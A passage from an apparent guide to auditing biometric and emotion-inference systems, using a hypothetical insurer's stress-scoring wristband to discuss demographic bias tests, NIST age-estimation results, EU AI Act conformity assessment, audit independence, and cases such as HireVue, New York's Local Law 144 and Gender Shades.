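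The draft recommendations exclude general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, so they wouldn't cover the wristband if its maker sold it for that purpose in the United States. The oximeter results also don't prove that the band has the same fault. An oximeter compares how much light of two colours the blood absorbs, whereas a pulse sensor only has to time the beats. Bent and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, found no statistically significant difference in heart-rate accuracy between skin tones, though errors were larger when people moved and varied between devices. They tested only 53 people, so they could have missed a modest difference between skin tones. The insurer's auditor should compare the band with a chest monitor on wearers of every skin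 tone, and check heart-rate variability as well as heart rate, since one missed beat can badly distort the variability measurement.

### Labels, models and the stress of being tested

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) gives an early example of a gap between groups in the output of facial emotion recognition models. Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Among players who smiled equally, Face++ still scored Black players as angrier. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as smiles widened.

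Rhue didn't know what the players felt, so she couldn't calculate sensitivity or precision, but she could show that similar smiles got different scores. The training labels are one plausible source of the difference. If the people who labelled the photographs saw anger more readily in Black faces, the models would have learned to give those faces higher anger scores. Her results are for products from 2018 and are weak evidence about current ones. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its emotion estimates.

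In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems in 2019 and again in 2020 on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults expressing emotions. All four systems were most accurate on the young adults and least accurate on the older ones. Accuracy differed little or not at all between men and women, so an audit that compared only the sexes would have missed the age gap.

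The auditor can look for the source of the wristband's gap between groups A and B by replacing one part of the system at a time. She first runs the maker's software on pulse recordings from a chest monitor instead of the band. If the gap disappears, the band's sensor was the cause. If it remains, she compares the original labels with the wearers' own reports. A model trained on "public speaking" recordings may fail in group B because people in that group find something else stressful. If she finds no problem with the labels, she checks whether group B's scores are lower overall, so that the same threshold detects fewer of its stressed members.

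Sometimes the situation causes the gap, even when the instruments work perfectly. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph test in the way examiners expect of liars. Similarly, a customer whom insurers have treated with suspicion before may be tense whenever she remembers the band on her wrist.

### NIST's public test of age estimation

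Since 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public test of software that estimates age from a face. Supermarkets and websites with adult content use such software. Estimates of age are much easier to check than estimates of stress because official records show people's birth dates.

NIST explains on the project's website that any developer in the world can take part for free and submit a new version every four months. NIST runs the software on its own computers without needing to know how it works. It uses around eleven million photographs from American visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Hanaoka (2025) writes in *FATE* that the agency does not share these datasets, which makes it hard for developers to tailor an algorithm to the test. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

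The main test imitates Challenge 25, a rule that many shops follow. The shop sells alcohol to anyone who looks 25 or older and asks everyone else for identification. If the legal limit is 18, a false positive is a 17-year-old whose estimated age is at least 25, because the shop would serve her without a check. The table gives false positive rates for 17-year-olds, taken from the August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). The number after each name is the version. The margins of error are as large as 6 percentage points.

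| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.45 |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% | 0.46 |
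| Hzailu 001 | 39% | 40% | 66% | 55% | 34% | 44% | 0.15 |

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which its records don't contain. Error rates are usually higher for girls than for boys and often lowest for Eastern Europeans, but Neurotechnology's algorithm did worst on East African boys and Dermalog's on Eastern European girls. An auditor therefore can't assume she knows which group a new product will do worst on.

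The Gini coefficient in the last column can be misleading. Economists use it to measure income inequality, and NIST uses it to measure how unequal the error rates are, with zero meaning perfect equality. By that measure, Hzailu's algorithm is the fairest in the table, because it accepts between a third and two thirds of the 17-year-olds in every group. Regula's looks very unequal, though its highest error rate is lower than Hzailu's lowest. Buyers should look at the size of the error rates before the Gini coefficient.

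Results also depend heavily on who is in the test. One algorithm from the American company ROC estimated that 2% of 14-year-olds and almost 30% of 20-year-olds were 25 or older. If the legal age for a product is 21, testing mostly 14-year-olds would make the algorithm look far safer than it is. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also calculate an average that weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to attempt a purchase.

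A shop can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but more adults will then have to show identification. For one developer's algorithm, raising the threshold from 25 to 31 cut the weighted false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3% but increased the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8% to 20% (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

Age estimation software has improved. The best algorithm's average error on the visa photographs NIST used in 2014 fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in the first round of the new test. In February 2026, a new entry from ROC estimated the ages of South Asian women with an average error of 2.5 years, a record according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups were also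 shrinking among the newest algorithms. In that May 2026 update, a new version from Dermalog had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate, 1.7% with a margin of 1 point.

NIST updated its results again in late July. No algorithm is best at everything. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the age groups, the threshold and the image resolution.

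The test has limits as a model for audits. It uses stored photographs, so it doesn't measure how people behave in front of a shop's camera or whether make-up fools the software. NIST sets no pass mark, since a wine shop and a chat room for teenagers have different requirements. Nor can it force anyone to take part or to withdraw a bad product. But a regulator or a customer can compare named products on the same faces, which nobody can yet do for stress scores.

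### The sensitive data a bias test needs

To compare errors between ethnic groups, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. To check whether the band fails people with heart disease, she has to know who has it. The GDPR's general ban on processing health data also covers data about ethnic origin, so a company can end up unable to detect discrimination because it respected people's privacy. (Age and sex are not special categories under the GDPR, so those comparisons are easier.)

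Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, provides an exception. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier version covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI. Both the wristband's maker and the insurer could therefore use it.

Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the company must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit their reuse and control who sees them. It must also record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who wants to repeat the test after a software update should keep the code and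 the group totals, because the company may have deleted the individual records by then.

The hardest condition for an audit to meet is that no "other parties" may receive or access the data. In this example, the insurer knows which customers declared a heart condition, while the maker has the detailed pulse recordings. Neither could use Article 4a to share its sensitive data with the other. It is also unclear whether an outside auditor counts as another party. A contractor who only follows the insurer's instructions might not, but an auditor who decides for herself what to test is more likely to. The auditor could avoid this problem by writing the test, watching the insurer run it and taking away only the totals. She could also recruit her own volunteers and ask for their explicit consent, although they may differ from the insurer's customers.

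Article 4a permits testing for bias but doesn't require it, and the part that covers the insurer states this explicitly. An insurer that chose not to test would still be liable under discrimination law if its refusals were unlawful. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias.

### Disability, and groups too small to count

Combining people with different disabilities into one group can hide errors, even when the data is good. People who sweat heavily because of a medical condition may get high stress scores, while people whose heart medication slows their pulse may get low ones. Suppose the auditor tests 50 unstressed wearers of each kind, and the band flags 15 of those with the sweating condition and 2 of those on heart medication. If she combines them as "disabled wearers", the band flags 17 out of 100, and the impact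 ratio compared with groups A and B is again 1.0. She would miss that the band flags 30% of the people with the sweating condition. She should instead group wearers by how their condition affects the signal.

Error rates also leave out people who get no result. If the band can't produce a score for someone with an irregular heartbeat, she counts as neither a correct result nor an error. NIST therefore publishes how often each algorithm fails to give an estimate. One version from the company Jumio failed on 4.3% of the border photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, while most algorithms failed on almost none. The auditor should publish the same figure for each group of wearers and find out what the insurer does with customers who have no score.

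The NIST results also show why testing one characteristic at a time is not enough. Innovatrics' algorithm has an average false positive rate of about 7% for girls across the three regions in the table and about 10% for East Africans of both sexes, but its rate for East African girls is 17%. The *Gender Shades* study found a similar pattern in 2018, when software that guessed people's sex from their faces did worst on darker-skinned women.

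But combining characteristics quickly makes the groups too small. Two sexes, four age bands and six regions give 48 groups. If the auditor recruits 4,000 wearers and spreads them evenly, each group has about 83 people, of whom about eight are stressed, so the margins of error would be very large. If she also compared each group with the rest at the usual 5% significance level, she could expect two or three statistically significant gaps even if the band worked equally well for everyone.

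The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a few combinations in advance, based on how the sensor works and who would suffer most from an error, and recruiting extra people from those groups. NIST's photographs are labeled with age and, in some cases, sex and country of birth, so an auditor can't use them to test how the software treats people with facial paralysis, even though there are millions of them. For rare conditions, the auditor has to find people who have them and study each person individually. If a woman with a sweating disorder wears the band for two uneventful weeks and her score never drops below 80, the auditor learns that the band can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

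## Commissioning and judging a third-party audit

The insurer could run all these tests itself, but its customers and its regulator would then have to trust a company that profits from a good result. In a third-party audit, someone else runs the tests, or at least checks them. The audit's value depends largely on choices made before the auditor sees any data: who does the work, who pays, which criteria apply, what the auditor may examine and who will read the report.

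### Hiring an auditor

The maker holds the model and the training data. An insurer that wants an audit of the whole scheme should therefore write the auditor's access to both into its contract with the maker before buying the bands, while it has more bargaining power.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets published criteria derived from a law or standard. The proposal draws on the team's work as paid auditors at the American firm BABL AI. Each criterion must be precise enough for the auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets it. For a wristband that gives its wearer a score, "the score is reasonably consistent" is too vague. A better criterion would be that when 100 volunteers wear a band on each wrist for a day, the two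 scores differ by no more than five points for at least 95 of them. Someone still has to justify the five-point limit, and the maker shouldn't do so after seeing the results.

The auditor can run the tests herself or check the quality of tests that the client has run. Lam and colleagues' procedure uses the second approach. It costs less when the client has its own audit team, and they argue that an auditor who does the testing may not be impartial enough to judge it. But with biometric inference, the client's choice of tests is often the problem. A maker that has tested only people sitting at a desk can submit flawless records of those tests. The insurer's auditor should at least repeat the inexpensive tests herself, including on people who have climbed stairs or drunk coffee, and on people wearing two bands at once.

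Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if she has no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays for the audit under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Birhane and colleagues would call the second kind internal. Either way, the insurer can strengthen her position by paying a fixed fee regardless of the result and buying nothing else from her. It should also give her the final say over the wording of the report.

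The contract should also cover publication. According to Lam and colleagues, most audits of algorithms never reach the public, often because the client insists on confidentiality. A private report may help the maker fix its product, but an insurance supervisor can't ask questions about a report it doesn't know exists. A sensible arrangement would be to give the supervisor the full report and publish a version that leaves out trade secrets but includes the criteria, the methods and the results for each group.

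### What each level of access reveals

Auditors often have to work with whatever access the company allows. For the wristband, there are four main levels:

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What she can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: she wears the bands or feeds in recordings, and reads the scores | Whether exercise raises the score, whether two bands agree, how often the band is wrong about her own volunteers | Why it makes mistakes, and what the insurer does with the scores |
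| Training data and documents | Who took part, where the labels came from, whether the same people appear in the training and test data | Whether the product on sale matches the documents |
| Model internals | Which inputs affect the score, and by how much | Whether those inputs have anything to do with stress |
| Live deployment | Who loses cover, how often staff overrule a score, which customers get no score | Whether a flagged customer was really stressed, unless someone asked her at the time |

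Suppose the band gives night-shift nurses high scores. If the auditor can only query the model, she can discover this by recruiting some nurses, provided she thinks of it. She learns from the documents that the maker recorded all its volunteers in the daytime. She finds inside the model that the time of day is an input and adds nine points at 3 a.m., whatever the wearer's pulse. The insurer's records show that 60 night workers have lost their cover. She needs the model's internals to pin down the cause, but she couldn't have learned from them that anyone was harmed.

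Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, and the nurses' case supports them. But if the auditor of a stress score has to negotiate for access, she should ask for the labels and for access to real wearers before the model's parameters, because even complete knowledge of how the model computes the score can't show what made someone's heart beat faster.

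One advantage of queries is that the auditor can buy bands in a shop without telling the maker, so the maker can't prepare a special version for her. That risk is plausible, since Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

From December 2027, the maker of a new high-risk system will have to complete a conformity assessment under the European Commission's *Article 43* before selling it in the EU. For most purposes in Annex III, including pricing life insurance, makers check their own systems, a procedure called "internal control".

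Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, face a stricter rule. Their providers may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. If the standards don't exist, the Commission can issue "common specifications" in their place.

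A provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if:

- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available;
- it has ignored the harmonised standard or applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but it hasn't applied them;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the body examines only the restricted part.

Providers can normally choose any notified body. If the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

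The mood-tracking wristband falls under both the biometric and insurance entries, so its maker can't rely on the easier route for insurance. This gives the maker a reason to relabel the band as only a measure of arousal, even when its customer is an insurer. The band would still be high-risk because it is used to price insurance, but the maker could probably check it without an outside auditor, although customers would be just as likely to lose their cover.

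Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system covered by both medical device law and Annex III of the AI Act goes through the medical device procedure, with the Act's requirements added.

The notified body's powers cover several levels of access in the table. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require the provider to run more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It may examine the model itself only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. It can visit the provider's premises, and it periodically audits the provider's quality management.

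Annex VII doesn't give the notified body access to the insurer's records, however. The body could certify that the band meets the Act's requirements without learning that the insurer refuses to renew policies above a score of 80, so the insurer still needs an audit of its own decisions. The insurer should ask the maker for the full assessment as well as the certificate, because the body sends its reasoning to the maker and the annex doesn't require the body to publish it.

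A software update that substantially modifies the system requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the original assessment don't count as substantial. The notified body must also review other changes that could affect compliance. Because the provider has an incentive to describe future updates as broadly as possible, the notified body should ask exactly how each one could change the score.

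### Missing standards and new assessors

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard published by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as meant for providers of AI systems in any sector. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

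Following EN 18286 won't be enough to let the wristband's maker check its own system. The standard covers quality management, which is a separate duty of the provider, while Article 43 ties self-assessment to standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If these aren't ready in time, anyone who launches an emotion recognition system after the rules take effect will need a notified body. Outside checks will become optional once they are available.

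The people who write the standards will therefore help decide what providers must prove and whether anyone else checks the proof. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to be more transparent about how the standards are developed.

The 2026 amendment also introduced codes for the kinds of system each notified body may assess. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV*, these include AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification), AIB 0202 (biometric categorisation) and AIB 0203 (emotion recognition). Other codes, such as AIH 0202 (machine learning on signals and audio) and AIH 0204 (images and video), describe the technology. According to an independent explainer, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a body designated for one category can't assess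 another.

The wristband's maker should look for a body with codes AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. A company that reads emotions from faces would look for AIH 0204 instead. A buyer can use the codes to rule bodies out, but they cover systems and software techniques, so they don't show whether a body employs anyone who understands the physiology of sweat.

Some companies are preparing for this work. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation to assess all three kinds of biometric system. DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the same council. Accreditation attests to a company's competence, but the company becomes a notified body under the Act only after a national authority designates it. Anyone hiring an assessor should therefore check its designation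 and codes rather than rely on a press release about accreditation.

In October 2026 BSI launched three assurance schemes, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). For biometric systems, BSI offers to evaluate technical documentation, quality management and supporting evidence (BSI, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*). It also sells a service called AI Performance, which tests algorithms and datasets. An insurer that sees BSI's name in the maker's brochure should ask which of these the maker bought, and whether BSI tested the band on anyone during physical activity, such as climbing stairs.

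### HireVue and ORCAA

An audit can also mislead people when the client describes it too generously. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's video interviews, including its analysis of candidates' faces. HireVue later hired ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm.

ORCAA's December 2020 report covered one use of the software, ready-made assessments for screening early-career candidates. The auditors considered how this use might fail and for whom, and interviewed people with a stake in it.

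HireVue announced the result in January 2021, quoting the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same announcement, it said that it had given up facial analysis. The audit can't have prompted that decision, because HireVue had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020, months before ORCAA reported.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that ORCAA's report didn't support a claim that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. ORCAA had examined a narrow use, not the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that had drawn most of the criticism.

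An audit can reasonably have a narrow scope, since auditors cannot examine everything and a careful study of one product can be more useful than a quick look at ten. A narrow scope becomes a problem when readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. Someone who saw only the announcement could easily have thought that ORCAA had cleared the facial analysis, but the audit does not establish whether a candidate's face reveals anything about how well she would do the job.

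The insurer's auditor can guard against this in her contract by requiring the insurer to name the product, version and use whenever it mentions her findings, and by reserving the right to correct the insurer in public.

### New York City's bias audits

Researchers know more about the audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 than about any other mandatory audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The law applies in the same way whether a tool scores applicants' voices or their résumés, so the evidence concerns how compulsory audits work, not biometric inference.

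The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, she first finds the median score of all applicants and then the share of each group that scored above it. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a video interview, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 45% ÷ 55%, or 0.82.

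Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it doesn't stop an employer from continuing to use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, although discrimination law still applies. The auditor doesn't have to test for bias by age or disability, or check that the tool's scores predict anything about the job.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a stress score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

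For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13. When an employer has posted no report, applicants and other outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law, didn't use such a tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition. The researchers call this "null compliance".

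For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the scheme and concluded that it had failed to create an effective audit regime. After industry lobbying, the definition of a covered tool had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four different roles that were all called "auditor". Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they help explain why Wright and colleagues found so few reports.

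The city also did little to find employers that should have published an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

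New York tried a weak form of compulsory audit, so its experience doesn't show that compulsory audits can't work. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, a bad result had no direct legal consequence, and hardly anyone checked whether they complied. A law for stress scores would need to avoid all three faults. The EU's rules do better on consequences, because a notified body must refuse to certify a system that doesn't meet the requirements.

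### Five DNA audits that met the standard

Clearer rules about who must be audited wouldn't be enough if the audit standard were weak. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in American crime laboratories. The laboratories use software to analyse samples that may contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe found at a crime scene. The software compares the sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates how well the evidence fits the theory that he contributed to the sample, compared with the theory that he didn't. This isn't biometric inference in the sense used here, but the testing problem is similar because nobody knows the true answer in a real case.

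Before using such software, a laboratory has to test it and establish its operating range, the kinds of sample for which it works acceptably. Mixtures from more people and samples with less DNA tend to be harder to analyze. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the operating range.

In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for this testing. The researchers compared it with five public reports from laboratories and decided that all five could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with what the standard was meant to achieve:

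- The standard aimed at a test of the whole process, including the people. The laboratories mostly measured the software, although its results depend heavily on an analyst's judgement, such as her estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.
- It was meant to produce limits on use wherever the software failed. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.
- It was meant to let outsiders check the work. The reports left out details that they would need.

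Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. Key terms are undefined, and laboratories can meet instructions to "address" or "consider" certain matters with little or no testing. In a third federal case, *Anderson*, the judge still counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results.

Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done more than it wrote down. The laboratories were also examining their own use of the software, so these weren't third-party audits. But an outside auditor following the same text could have produced the same reports and complied with it just as fully.

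The wristband's maker could easily exploit vague wording in a standard. If the standard required it to "consider the effect of exercise on the score", it might comply just by writing a paragraph saying that it had. A stricter version would require it to measure at least 50 volunteers at rest and after ten minutes on the stairs, publish both sets of scores, and state when users should ignore the result. The European standards are still unfinished. If their wording is vague, the maker could follow them, check itself and sell a band that nobody else has tested.

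Critics use the term "audit washing" when an inadequate system gains credibility because someone has audited it. Jin and colleagues suggest that standards should state who must do what and set minimum tests, and that people other than the intended users should help write them. Laboratories prefer flexible rules, but defendants have more to gain from strict ones. Policyholders would be in a similar position to defendants if makers and insurers wrote the standard for stress scores.

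### Paying auditors without buying the result

Paid audits are still useful despite this record, because regulators have limited staff, and journalists and academics without a contract often can't get the training data or the insurer's records. A paid auditor can make access to both a condition of the job. She can also return every year, which a journalist is unlikely to do.

Lam and colleagues take financial auditing as their model. Companies pay the firms that check their accounts, and investors still rely on the results because professional rules, licensing and the threat of lawsuits constrain the auditors. These safeguards can fail, as when EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. The comparison is also limited because accountants have detailed standards for defining revenue, while psychologists still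 disagree about how to define stress.

The most common proposals for regulating AI auditors are modelled on rules in finance. Accreditation would require auditors to show that they are competent and follow a code of ethics. Other rules would stop them from selling consultancy to companies they audit, or make them liable for false assurances. These measures would probably remove the worst auditors, but they would do less to relieve the pressure on competent ones to please a client who can hire someone else next year.

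**Assigned auditors** would address that pressure directly, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests they could help. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

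The researchers introduced several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat checks. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than stress, but an inspector could still repeat the tests that don't depend on how a customer felt, such as wearing two bands at once or replaying old recordings through the current software.

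EU law has taken only part of this advice. States designate notified bodies, but most providers choose which one to use. A provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body, which prevents it from trying several at once. It can still start with the one it expects to be most lenient.

**Public reports** would let researchers and competitors find mistakes that a client would prefer to ignore. Lam and colleagues consider at least partial publication essential. In New York, a duty to publish hasn't been enough because employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them, so a public register of the systems that need an audit would let people see which reports were missing.

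It seems worth the trouble to have the insurance supervisor assign the auditor, and to pay the auditor from a common fund, when a score can cause people to lose their life insurance. An accredited auditor chosen by the maker would probably be enough for an app that suggests breathing exercises.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

A reader doesn't need to be a statistician to spot a weak audit. These questions would expose most of the problems described above:

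- **What exactly did the auditor examine?** The report should name the product, the software version and the use.
- **Who chose and paid the auditor?** Look for other business between the two companies, and for any right of the client to change or suppress the report.
- **What would have counted as failure?** If the report gives no answer, or the client set the limits after seeing the data, a pass means little.
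- **Did the auditor run any tests herself?** A review of the maker's own results can't reveal the tests that it never tried.
- **Where did the ground truth come from?** The report should say whether the labels were wearers' own reports, laboratory tasks or another company's stress scores.
- **Who took part?** The report should give the number of people in each group, the margins of error and the number who got no score.
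- **What did the auditor ask for and not receive?** A refusal to share the training data belongs in the report, because it limits every conclusion about the labels.
- **What may the client no longer do?** If the auditor found that heat raises the score, there should be a restriction on using scores from hot days, or a reason why none is necessary.
- **When does the result expire?** The report should say which software updates would require a new test. Without that, the maker could still be advertising a pass three versions later.

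## Acting on the findings: repair, withdrawal, penalty or ban

Suppose an auditor reports that coffee raises the wristband's stress score as much as a stressful task does. The insurer can file the report and keep refusing to renew policies. It is more likely to stop if customers and competitors can read the report, or if a regulator can order it to stop. The maker can also argue for months about a vague phrase such as "concerns over validity", but if the report says that coffee raised the average score of 40 volunteers by 14 points, the maker has a specific result to disprove or a fault to fix.

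The possible responses are listed below, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The inference is sound, and the maker can remove the cause of the errors | The maker retrains a model that had seen too few older people |
| Restricted use | The inference works only in conditions that users can recognise | The insurer ignores scores from hot days |
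| Withdrawal | The inference fails at its purpose, and no repair is in sight | The maker stops selling a score that can't tell coffee from stress |
| Fine | The company broke a legal duty | The insurer never informed customers about the stress score |
| Deletion of the model | The company built it with data it had no right to use | The maker trained it on readings that customers had shared only for breathing exercises |
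| Prohibition | The practice harms people even when the system works, or checking each case keeps failing | A law stops all employers from tracking moods |

The severe responses need different kinds of evidence as well as more of it. A badly inaccurate model should come off the market, but its inaccuracy doesn't justify deleting it if the maker collected the training data lawfully. A fine doesn't remove a faulty product, so the Hungarian regulator fined Budapest Bank and also ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

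### Naming companies in public

Publicity can push a company to act even when no regulator does. The clearest test comes from an early AI audit of software that guessed people's sex from their faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers then simplified to "lighter" and "darker".

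Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. They misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The pattern was much the same in the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses, so poor pictures can't fully explain the gap.

The researchers sent the companies their results without company names in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way, giving a company time to respond but no power to stop publication. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then all three original companies had released new versions of their systems, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months.

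| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These results suggest that naming companies worked, but the study wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved too. The researchers also didn't choose these two companies at random. They added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so Kairos had also been exposed to some of the publicity.

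The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. The researchers hadn't shared their photographs, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the researchers' 17%, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. An auditor should therefore ask which cases a maker's figures leave out.

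A repair may not carry over to other tasks. In 2019 NIST found that face verification software could falsely match Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. A repair can also cause new harm, as when IBM assembled a more varied set of faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to help develop face recognition.

The wristband's maker would be harder to shame into a repair than the companies in *Gender Shades*. Those companies could easily check whether their products' answers were right, and they appear to have improved the products largely by using more varied data. More varied data wouldn't help a wristband that can't distinguish the effects of coffee from those of stress.

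### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference

Microsoft had almost closed its gender classifier's error gap by 2018, but in June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the classifier, along with its tools for inferring emotion and age from faces. Microsoft (2022) gave three reasons for dropping emotion inference: experts don't agree on what emotions are, inferences from faces may not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people, and the practice raises heightened privacy concerns. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* adds that customers could misuse such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

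More training data would not have addressed any of these reasons, so withdrawing the tools made more sense than repairing them. New customers lost access immediately, but existing ones could keep using the tools until 30 June 2023. That gave them time to rebuild their products, but for another year the tools also kept producing inferences that Microsoft no longer defended.

Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face, a cloud service that other companies build into their products. Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions. It also kept the face analysis for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to blind people. That exception is easy to defend because the people using the information can't see the faces themselves.

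A voluntary withdrawal binds only the company that makes it. Microsoft could change its mind, and its customers could buy emotion inference elsewhere.

### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

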